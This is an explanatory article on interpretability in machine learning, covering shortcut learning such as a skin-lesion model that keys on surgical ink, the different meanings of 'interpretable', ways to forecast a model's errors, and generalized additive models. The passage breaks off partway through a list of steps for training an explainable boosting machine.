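# Whether interpretable models make AI errors predictable, and what "interpretable" means

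## What a trained model learns, and what it means to predict its errors

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs, though researchers use the word in several ways. Interest in it grew as models moved into medicine, criminal justice and finance, where a wrong output can harm people's health or lead to the loss of their liberty. One common argument for interpretability is that a person who can inspect a model can predict where it will be wrong. Whether that is true depends on what the model has learned and what counts as predicting its errors.

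### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the models in this debate come from supervised learning, in which a developer starts by collecting past cases. Each case has features, the inputs the model will use (a patient's age, a blood-pressure reading, the pixels of a photograph), and a label, the answer the model should give (survived or died, benign or malignant). A training algorithm then searches a large family of mathematical functions for one whose outputs come close to the labels, and that function is the model. Nobody writes the model's rule by hand, and the search does not favour rules that a person would find sensible.

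A function flexible enough to memorise every training case could score perfectly on those cases and still be useless for new patients. Developers therefore split their cases at random before training. They train the model on one part, the training set, and measure its performance on the rest, the held-out test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good test result as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future cases from the same distribution as the training data. Because the contract covers only average performance, it does not identify which cases the model will get wrong, and it no longer applies when cases come from a different distribution.

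For a yes-or-no outcome, the model usually gives a probability, which can be judged separately on ranking and calibration. The AUC measures ranking, as the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random case that had the outcome than to a random case that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome.

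Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that a model can rank patients well while giving badly wrong probabilities. Their example, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change. But the probabilities would then be too low to support advanced surgery, even for a woman at extremely high risk.

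### How a bad rule earns a good score

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. Doctors often draw around a lesion with surgical ink when they suspect cancer, so ink appears in most of the malignant photographs and few of the benign ones. A developer trains a model on 800 of the photographs and holds out the other 200 to test it. The clinic then uses the model on 200 new patients, who are photographed before a doctor examines them.

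| | Training set (800) | Held-out test set (200) | In use (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ink | 360 | 90 | 0 |
| Malignant, no ink | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign, ink | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Benign, no ink | 380 | 95 | 100 |
| Rule "ink means malignant": correct | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Rule "irregular border means malignant": correct | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If the algorithm has to choose between these two rules, it will choose ink, which fits the training labels better. Testing on the held-out set cannot reveal the mistake, because the random split gave both sets the same ink pattern. About 95% of inked lesions and 10% of the rest are malignant in each set, so a model that predicts those two probabilities is well calibrated and has a held-out AUC of 0.925. In use, the model gives every patient the same 10% probability of malignancy, so its AUC drops to 0.5 and it misses all 100 cancers.

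D'Amour and colleagues cite a real example, a neural network (a model that passes its inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers) that relied heavily on surgical ink markings when it classified skin lesions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that test data for image models often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so scores stay high until deployment. One classifier they mention recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

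In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that passes the held-out test but fails on systematically different data. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, size or position could each separate the two categories, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended answer. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance on test images where position no longer predicted category.

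In the ink example, the model learns the bad rule because it scores higher. D'Amour and colleagues show that problems can arise even when a bad rule has no such advantage. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting numbers. The models got nearly identical held-out scores but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. An error forecast based on one trained model may therefore not hold for another trained in nearly the same way.

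Testing on patients from another place or period, which medical researchers call external validation, catches some of these failures. It would catch the ink rule if the new photographs lacked ink, either because researchers suspected the ink or because they happened to choose a clinic whose photographs had none.

### Reading the rule instead

A more direct remedy is to show the rule to a dermatologist, who would immediately reject it because ink does not cause cancer and doctors mark the skin after they become suspicious. The dermatologist would be using domain knowledge, which is what experts in a field hold to be true independently of the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for interpretability to the gap between test-set performance and the consequences of real use. For example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because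 they had received more aggressive treatment.

The expert does need to see the model's rule, though, not just a table of the data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which may be in the data without the model using it, from a shortcut, which the model relies on. The review describes a pathology model whose internal features identified the hospital a tissue sample came from with an AUC of 0.948, but the model hardly needed this information to detect disease. When a researcher removed most of it, lowering that AUC to 0.579, the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

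Many models have no rule that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls two kinds of function black boxes: those too complicated for any human to comprehend and those that a company keeps proprietary. Large neural networks are usually the first kind. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is proprietary, and Rudin reports that it is no more accurate than a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes. A court could order a company to disclose a proprietary model, but disclosure would not help anyone understand a model that is too complicated to comprehend.

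Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for inputs that differ in kind from the training data. The inkless photographs are a mild case, because the training set had plenty of them and only their proportion has changed. A photograph of a burn or a tattoo would be a stronger case. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that usage varies. Some researchers reserve the term for classes absent from training, while others include changes of style or setting. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives an example of each. A classifier trained on cats and dogs is built on the implicit assumption that no other classes exist, so it will label a horse as one or the other. A classifier trained on photographs of dogs will probably fail on drawings of dogs.

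### Three forecasts

An error forecast is a prediction of where or how a model will be wrong, made before anyone sees the outputs. People who say they can predict a model's errors may mean any of three things, which a spam filter can illustrate.

- **Which learned relationship will mislead.** The filter has learned that the word "invoice" goes with spam. Someone reads this off and forecasts trouble for any user who starts a business.
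- **Which individual cases will be wrong.** Of the 300 messages that arrived today, these 12 are in the wrong folder.
- **How the model will act on new kinds of input.** The filter has only ever processed English, and next week the user's Portuguese relatives start writing. Someone forecasts that it will block them all.

Someone who is good at one of these forecasts may not be good at the others. Suppose the dermatologist can read the ink rule perfectly. The first forecast is easy. The second is only partly possible, because the dermatologist knows that every error on the new patients will be a missed cancer but would have to diagnose the patients to pick out the 100 whose cancers the model will miss. As for the third, whether a tattoo triggers the rule depends on exactly what the model responds to, which the phrase "ink means malignant" does not specify.

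Different users also need different forecasts. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model may need only the first forecast. A doctor treating a patient wants the second, and Lipton notes that trust can depend on *which* examples a model gets right as well as how many. The third matters most for systems that constantly encounter unfamiliar situations, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes it as a measure of whether researchers have understood a model at all.

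### What makes a forecast count

It is easy to find a reason for a mistake after it happens. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prediction in machine learning, which is just a model's output, from a scientific prediction, which is a testable expectation whose failure counts against the theory behind it. They ask that claims about how a model works be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards.

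So a forecast has to be made before the test, and it has to be specific enough to be wrong. "The model looks at relevant parts of the image" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. A testable forecast is "If the ink is erased from the 90 inked cancers in the test set, the model will call most of them benign." D'Amour and colleagues call this sort of check a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to test a stated expectation.

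A forecast should also beat a simple baseline. If a model is right 92.5% of the time, a forecaster who predicts "correct" for every case will also be right 92.5% of the time, without identifying a single error. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) includes surpassing standard baselines in its checklist for interpretability research. For individual cases, the usual baseline is the model's own confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigns to any answer. This baseline predicts that the errors will be among the cases with the lowest confidence.

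This baseline requires no insight into the model and is hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that no common method outperformed it across a range of realistic sources of failure. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that methods based on an image classifier's internal features consistently do worse than confidence at spotting its misclassifications, but that combining the two helps. Their combination matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 test conditions, though the gains can be very small, at 0.42 percentage points for one version of a network and 0.08 for another whose confidence was already a better guide to its errors.

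Sorting by confidence doesn't reveal errors that a model makes with high confidence. The ink model assigns about a 90% probability of being benign to each of its 100 missed cancers, the same as it assigns to the healthy patients, so sorting by confidence can't separate the two groups. Shin and Kim give a reason why real networks can fail this way. One network they study represents an image by 768 numbers, then reduces these to a single confidence value. For small changes to the 768 numbers, only movement along one of 768 independent directions alters that value.

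For language models, the difference between predicting from internals and predicting from outward signals is also small. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) studies a related question, whether a model will revise its answer. A probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity, reached an AUC of 0.921, while a combination of outward signals reached 0.901. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the internals separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence.

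Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on one image classifier. The confidence of a single ordinary model was highly competitive at picking out likely errors, but several methods, including ensembles (which pool separately trained copies of a model), clearly beat it at flagging images from outside the training distribution. In a set of lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which calibration worsened as the test images became more corrupted, and concludes that confidence stops tracking accuracy under severe shift. In another example from the notes, the AI model Claude was asked where a photo of a bridge in Kyoto was taken. Under heavy blur it answered Lake Como in Italy, and its stated confidence did not fall below 60% at any level of blur.

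The model's confidence can't be compared with the first forecast, because it applies to individual cases and the forecast is about relationships. A fairer comparison might be with an expert who has studied the data but never seen the model. If that expert names the same suspect relationships, reading the model has added little beyond confirming that it uses them.

### The hope and the doubt

The most ambitious version of the claim concerns large neural networks. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings do not use AI because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He argued that better interpretability could greatly improve people's ability to "set bounds on the range of possible errors". Setting such a bound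 is harder than building a good record of predicting mistakes, because the bound must hold for every input a system may meet, including kinds that nobody has tried, and a single error outside it proves it wrong. Amodei did not say that the tools existed yet, but bet that there would be a reliable diagnostic method within five to ten years.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that years of work on describing the internal computations of neural networks have failed to give insight into how AI behaves. Nanda writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he does not expect current research to produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability, but he still thinks the field is worth the investment.

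## Stating which meaning of "interpretable" is claimed

When a supplier tells a hospital that a model is interpretable, the claim could have at least seven meanings. It might mean that a doctor can work out the output by hand, that every number in the model stands for something a doctor would recognise, or only that a chart comes with each prediction. A model can have one of these properties without the others, and each supports different predictions about its errors. Lipton examined how researchers use the word and found that in many papers they call a model interpretable without saying what they mean.

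### Following the calculation

In the strictest sense, an interpretable model is *simulatable*, meaning that a person with the model's parameters can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS is simulatable, since anyone who knows a person's age and number of past crimes can apply the rules. Researchers can test for this by giving people the model and some inputs, then counting how many of the model's outputs they predict correctly. People who pass can also predict what the model will do with an input unlike anything in the training data, as long as the model's features can describe it. To predict an error, they also need some idea of the right answer, because simulating the model gives them only its output.

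A model's type doesn't determine whether it is simulatable. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, with an answer at the end of each branch. If every branch is 20 questions long, the tree has just over a million endpoints. A doctor could trace one patient's path in a few minutes but couldn't feasibly read the whole tree, and Lipton suggests that simulatability may need a separate version for each task. Tracing a path shows what the model does with that patient, but finding a bad rule before it affects any patient requires reading the rest of the tree.

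Lipton concludes that deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with very many inputs can all be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people often call linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so one with 5,000 features needs 5,000 multiplications for one prediction. A neural network with three inputs, four units in its middle layer and one output needs 16. These counts make his conclusion hard to deny, but it concerns only simulatability. Someone with a calculator could reproduce the small network's outputs without being able to say what any of its four middle units stands for, while each of the 5,000 weights might have a plain meaning.

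Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if a person can state what every input, parameter and calculation means. A tree node that checks whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150 has such a meaning, but a model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Linear models sometimes need heavily engineered inputs to match a neural network's performance, so they can also be less decomposable than the network. One way to test decomposability is to show experts part of the model, ask them how the output will change if a feature changes, and compare their answers with what the model does. Decomposability is the natural basis for forecasting which learned relationship will mislead, because an expert can inspect the relationships one at a time.

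Even so, a weight with a clear meaning can be risky to read on its own. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, which can have a positive or negative association with flu depending on whether the model also has features such as old age. Suppose 800 of 1,000 older people are vaccinated, and 10% of them get flu, compared with 20% of the other 200. Among 1,000 younger people, only 200 are vaccinated, and the rates are 2% for the vaccinated and 4% for the rest. Vaccinated people have half the risk in both age groups. But across all 2,000 people, 8.4% of the vaccinated get flu, compared with 7.2% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older. A model without age as a feature would learn that vaccination goes with higher risk. An expert would object to that weight, and rightly if it were used to decide who should get the vaccine, but it accurately summarizes the data the model had.

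*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, a mathematician can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the usual methods for training deep networks will work on a new problem. Without a proof, a developer can retrain the model from several random seeds and compare the results. Algorithmic transparency doesn't directly support any of the three error forecasts, but it affects whether a forecast about a model still holds after the model is retrained.

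### Rules from the domain

Rudin holds that interpretability is specific to a domain and can have no all-purpose definition. Usually, though, an interpretable model is restricted in form so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the domain's structure. For tables of data, the restriction is often sparsity, meaning that the model uses few features or few rules, since people can handle only about seven things at once. Another restriction is a monotonic constraint, imposed in training, which ensures that raising a feature never lowers (or never raises) the prediction. A lender could use one to ensure that an extra missed payment never improves a credit score.

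To test a monotonic constraint, the lender can add missed payments to an applicant's record, hold everything else fixed, and see how the score changes. Some model designs guarantee the result for every possible input, so the lender can firmly predict that a missed payment alone will not improve the score, even for applicants unlike any in the training data. This rules out only one kind of mistake. Rudin describes a spectrum from models whose variables people understand jointly to models with a single light constraint like this one. A network with millions of parameters could qualify as interpretable at the lightly constrained end and remain a black box in every other respect.

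### Explaining a model from outside and inside

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output produced after training, usually with a separate method. It might highlight part of an image, list similar past cases, or divide a prediction among the features, as the common method SHAP does. Lipton sees an advantage in explaining an opaque model this way without reducing its accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they match what the model computes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a field divided between people who think only models designed for explanation can be explained and people who think black boxes can be too.

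Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be perfectly faithful, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A worse problem for error forecasting is that an explanation can reproduce the outputs well and still rely on the wrong features. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, it fitted a linear model to the tool's scores. Race mattered in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could have used race as a substitute for them. Anyone who trusted the linear model would predict that changing a defendant's recorded race would change the score, and that prediction might well be wrong.

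We can also use that forecast to test whether the explanation is faithful, by changing only the feature it cites and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Some explanations, such as counterfactual ones, pass this test almost automatically. Buijsman (2023) points out in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that a counterfactual explanation correctly identifies a small change to the input that would change the output. A statement such as "the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 more" describes only a small part of the model's behaviour, but the bank can confirm it by running the model once.

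*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to describe the internal computations of a neural network. In the skin-lesion example, a mechanistic claim might be that a group of units detects surgical ink and raises the malignancy score. A researcher could test this claim by switching those units off and checking whether the scores of inked photographs fall by the amount it implies. If they do, the researcher could use the claim to help forecast how the model will respond to new kinds of input, for example by checking whether a tattoo also activates the ink units.

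A correct description of a model's internals may still mean little to an expert in the field. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) note in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that physicists can inspect what the layers of an image network respond to and still struggle to connect it with anything physically meaningful.

### Understandable to whom

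Some definitions include the observer. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model, an event or an account.

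*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people look at the same model and only one can predict its outputs. The model gives a high output when exactly one of two switches is on, and a low output when neither or both are. A student who can use only weighted sums cannot match this pattern. If each switch raises the score on its own, both weights are positive, so turning on both switches must raise the score further. A researcher who can also use lines with a bend can match it by adding up the switches and subtracting 2 when both are on, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four combinations.

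The table collects the seven meanings.

| Meaning | What must be true | How to test it | Error forecast it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | A person can work out the output by hand in reasonable time | People predict outputs from inputs | How the model will act on new inputs that its features can describe |
| Decomposable | Every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can state | Experts predict how changing one feature will change the output | Which learned relationship will mislead |
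| Algorithmically transparent | People know what training will produce | A proof, or repeated retraining | None directly, but it affects whether a forecast survives retraining |
| Post-hoc explainable | A separate method gives a faithful account of the output | Change what the account names and watch the output | Which relationship will mislead and, for explanations of single outputs, which cases look suspect |
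| Constrained by the domain | The model obeys a stated rule from its field | A proof, or varying the constrained feature | Which mistakes the model cannot make, even on new inputs |
| Mechanistically described | An account of the internal parts matches what they do | Switch parts off or alter them | How the model will act on new kinds of input |
| Understandable to a given observer | That observer can use the model or explanation for a stated task | The observer does the task | Whichever forecast the task measures |

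### What the test score leaves out

According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when test scores omit something they care about, often because it is hard to measure. For example, a company that uses an algorithm for hiring wants to choose productive staff ethically and legally, but it can't easily turn ethics and legality into a number for the algorithm to maximise.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify their uncertainty about a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't do that for a scenario nobody has thought of. In one of their examples of incompleteness, a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. They do not think every system needs to be interpretable. Software that sorts mail by postal code can do without explanations,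 because mistakes do little harm or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solutions in real use.

They also set out three ways to evaluate interpretability, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people and real tasks. For the skin-lesion model, dermatologists would work with actual cases, and the researcher would measure whether the explanation helped them identify errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding baseline here, namely how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.
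- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people and simpler tasks, which lets researchers recruit members of the public instead of scarce specialists. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. The researcher picks a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree, and shows that a new method improves accuracy without making the tree deeper.

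The last kind is inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments on people have validated the stand-in. They also doubt that one stand-in can rank every sort of model. For instance, a researcher can't use sparsity alone to decide how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases).

Only some of these evaluations measure whether people can predict a model's errors. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output whether or not it is correct, so someone who knows the ink rule would score 100% on the clinic's new patients without identifying any errors. A high score is evidence that people can follow the model, but to show that they can foresee its errors, researchers have to ask them about errors.

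### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Many writers distinguish interpretability from explainability, but they disagree about which is which. Gambhir and colleagues call a model interpretable if its structure lets someone understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from input to output. Explainability further requires connecting that structure with domain knowledge. Under these definitions, someone interprets a model by reading its rule "ink means malignant" and explains it by recognising that ink reflects a doctor's earlier suspicion.

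The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses the meanings of the two words. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its guidance on managing AI risk, explainability refers to the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability refers to what its output means given the system's purpose. An earlier report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021), *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the distinction with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Gambhir and colleagues would put the fuel-flow account under interpretability.

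The reversal isn't exact, because relating a model to physics differs from telling a driver what to do, but the overlap is large enough to cause trouble. A supplier could meet a contract for an "interpretable" system, in NIST's sense, by giving clear advice about what each output means for the user, when the buyer had expected to see how the model worked. NIST's wording may also change, because its full guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision. However, the edits NIST lists from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan concern misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

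Zhong finds three positions in the literature on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but that some interpretable models don't yield valid explanations. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Zhong proposes distinguishing interpreting and explaining as activities. An analyst interprets evidence about a model and explains some of it to another person, who then has to interpret the explanation. A faithful explanation can therefore still fail if the recipient misreads it. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability in terms of conveying the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. This definition is closest to the post-hoc sense in the table.

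Laws more often describe what a person must receive. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Zhong notes that neither the Act nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the same kind of explanation for every output. In the United States, a rule that Broniatowski quotes requires lenders who refuse credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule in effect requires explanations to be faithful, so an explanation from a stand-in model that cited a feature the lender never used would not comply.

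A right to an explanation mainly helps people who are refused a loan contest that decision, and it doesn't necessarily help anyone predict the next mistake. A different clause of Article 13 comes closer to requiring an error forecast. Under that clause, the instructions for a high-risk system must cover known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A provider could compile that list from test results without anyone inspecting the model itself.

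### Proposals for one formal definition

Barbiero and colleagues think the confusion will last until interpretability has a mathematical definition, and they propose to build one from symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same, as turning a circle leaves its shape the same. Their starting point is a condition that they call inference equivariance. Let *f* be the model, *m* the user's mental model of it, and *T* a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The condition is that, for every input *x*,

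*T*(*f*(*x*)) = *m*(*T*(*x*)).

The equation requires that running the model and translating its answer give the same result as translating the input and letting the user predict. This is simulatability with the user included in the equation. Barbiero and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient, partly because nobody can check it for every input. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs.

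They therefore add three more conditions. The model must discard information irrelevant to the task. The remaining concepts must mean the same in the model as they do to the user, so that "red" in the model covers what the user would call red. And the model must combine those concepts in a form that the user can reason about. The student with the two switches could not meet this last condition. If the concepts are ten yes-or-no properties, there are only 1,024 combinations to check. The conditions exclude many models that people call interpretable, including decision trees and additive models (which sum one learned curve per feature) when their inputs are individual pixels.

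*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, has three conditions instead of four. It derives them for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited capacity for computation. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in ways the user can handle. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the answer. This prediction applies to unfamiliar images, and one photograph with a changed background could refute it.

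The earlier paper replies to the objection that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will, because the idea depends on the user and the task. It answers that three of the four conditions already refer to a human user. The later paper goes further, comparing changes in the assumptions about the user to changes in Euclid's postulates, which yield different but consistent geometries. The later paper thus concedes much of the objection. The theory offers a method for writing definitions, but someone still has to describe the user before it yields one.

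The conditions also don't require the model to be right. The ink rule meets all three conditions in the later paper, because the model and the dermatologist agree on what ink is, the output depends on nothing else, and the rule is very simple. Yet it misses every cancer among the new patients. A model meets the definition if a suitable user can follow its rule, but the user must know enough about skin cancer to see that this rule is bad.

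### Dropping the word

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, takes the opposite approach and would, where possible, discuss what people want interpretability for instead of interpretability itself. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a given technical property captures it. People usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as having good grounds to believe an output or avoiding discrimination, and treating it as the problem to solve makes other solutions easy to miss. A bank worried about discrimination can examine its training data and compare outcomes across groups. A doctor who disagrees with a model can have someone test which features it tracks, for example by erasing the ink from the clinic's photographs, without following the model's steps.

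Buijsman largely accepts the point about discrimination but thinks these substitutes are not enough for judging individual outputs. A model that is reliable overall will do worse on unusual cases. Other software can flag a case as unusual, but it can't tell the user whether the model handled that case sensibly or made a gross mistake. If a doctor and a model use the same features and reach opposite conclusions, a list of the features doesn't show whether to doubt the doctor or the model, whereas two people who disagree like this ask each other for reasons.

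This reply is about forecasting which cases will be wrong, and it depends on people spotting mistakes better when they understand why a model gave its output. Buijsman suspects that whether they do is partly an empirical question, and leaves it open. If experiments showed no such benefit, Krishnan's substitutes would look sufficient for this purpose.

Robbins, another philosopher whom Buijsman discusses, doubts that explanations could ever be worth having. He argues that an expert must already know which considerations are acceptable to use an explanation, and that an expert who knew this could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons they could never have written down. Almost anyone can tell whether someone has identified a cat for sensible reasons, yet rules that define every cat have proved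 very hard to write. Similarly, the dermatologist can immediately reject ink as a sign of malignancy but can't write a complete rule for malignancy.

Krishnan's advice is useful even to someone who sides with Buijsman. Once a hospital says that it aims to foresee errors, it can compare reading the model with other methods, such as sorting cases by confidence or testing at a second site. Grote takes a similar approach to medical models in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it interferes with ensuring that a model works beyond its original setting or with helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

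### A claim that someone can check

Lipton asks that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, would also have people specify which part of a machine learning system they want to explain and which part they are using to explain it. Zhong's framework records the question, the audience and the context for each explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that people differ in their expertise and in the time they have: a doctor at the bedside needs an answer quickly, while a scientist may have days to inspect a model. Together these suggest a form for the claim: *this property lets these people answer this question, as this test will show.*

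Take a vague claim of the kind a supplier might make: "Our sepsis model is interpretable, so doctors can anticipate its mistakes." In the checkable form, it could become:

> The model is decomposable in that its score is the sum of 20 curves, one for each feature. Intensive-care doctors who did not build the model can use the curves to name features that will cause errors at a second hospital. Before anyone runs the model there, twelve doctors will each study the curves for an hour and write down five features, with the range of values in which they distrust the model's predictions. A choice counts as correct if the model's average predicted risk for patients in that range differs from the observed rate by more than five percentage points. The claim fails if these doctors make no more correct choices than twelve others who have studied the training data but have not seen the curves.

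The five-point margin is arbitrary, but the supplier has to choose it before the results come in. The doctors who see only the data provide the baseline.

If the claim passed its test, the hospital would have evidence about which learned relationships are misleading. It would need a separate test to learn whether doctors can also pick out individual wrong predictions. In that test, doctors would see the curves alongside patients' records, and the hospital would compare how well they and the model's own confidence identify the errors.

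## Reading an additive model against medical knowledge

The sepsis score in the supplier's checkable claim was the sum of 20 curves, which makes it a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM can fit complicated patterns in a single feature, yet a doctor can still read it one graph at a time. The best-known case of people finding a dangerous mistake by reading a model before anyone used it on patients also involved an additive model.

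### How the score adds up

An additive model predicts an outcome with the formula

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ⱼ is the patient's value for feature *j*, such as an age of 86. The shape function *f*ⱼ is a learned curve that converts this value to points, which can be negative. The model adds the points for every feature to a constant baseline, *b*₀. On the left, E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability. The link function *g* converts that probability to the scale on which the model adds the points. In risk models this scale is usually log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of dying to the probability of surviving. To convert a total score *s* back to a probability, the model computes 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

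A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, −1 means 27%, −2 means 12% and −3 means 5%. An extra point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting score. Going from −3 to −2 adds 7 percentage points, while going from −1 to 0 adds 23. A curve therefore shows how much a feature changes the score, but a reader needs the patient's other features to work out how much it changes the risk.

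Logistic regression, the traditional method in medicine, is an additive model that uses a straight line for each variable. If the line for age slopes upwards, each extra year adds the same number of points, whether the patient is 25 or 75. A GAM can keep the points flat until age 50 and then raise them steeply.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses an extended additive model called GA2M, which adds a few terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for pairs of features. One pair in its pneumonia model is age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among patients with cancer, risk is highest for the youngest adults. Separate curves for age and cancer can't represent this, because the cancer curve would add the same number of points at every age.

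A pair term needs a heat map instead of a line graph. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes that the graphs of an additive model show exactly how it computes a prediction, but that adding pairs gives up some interpretability for accuracy. GA2M limits this loss by using few pairs. The pneumonia model uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features.

### How training produces the curves

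Statisticians first fitted additive models in the 1980s with smooth curves called splines. GA2M builds its curves from very small decision trees instead. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the steps for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular implementation of GA2M. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje used it to predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

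1. The software gives every case the same starting score, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data.
2. It calculates each case's residual, which is the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.
3. It fits a tree with at most three endpoints to the residuals, using only one feature, and adds 1% of the tree's output to the scores.
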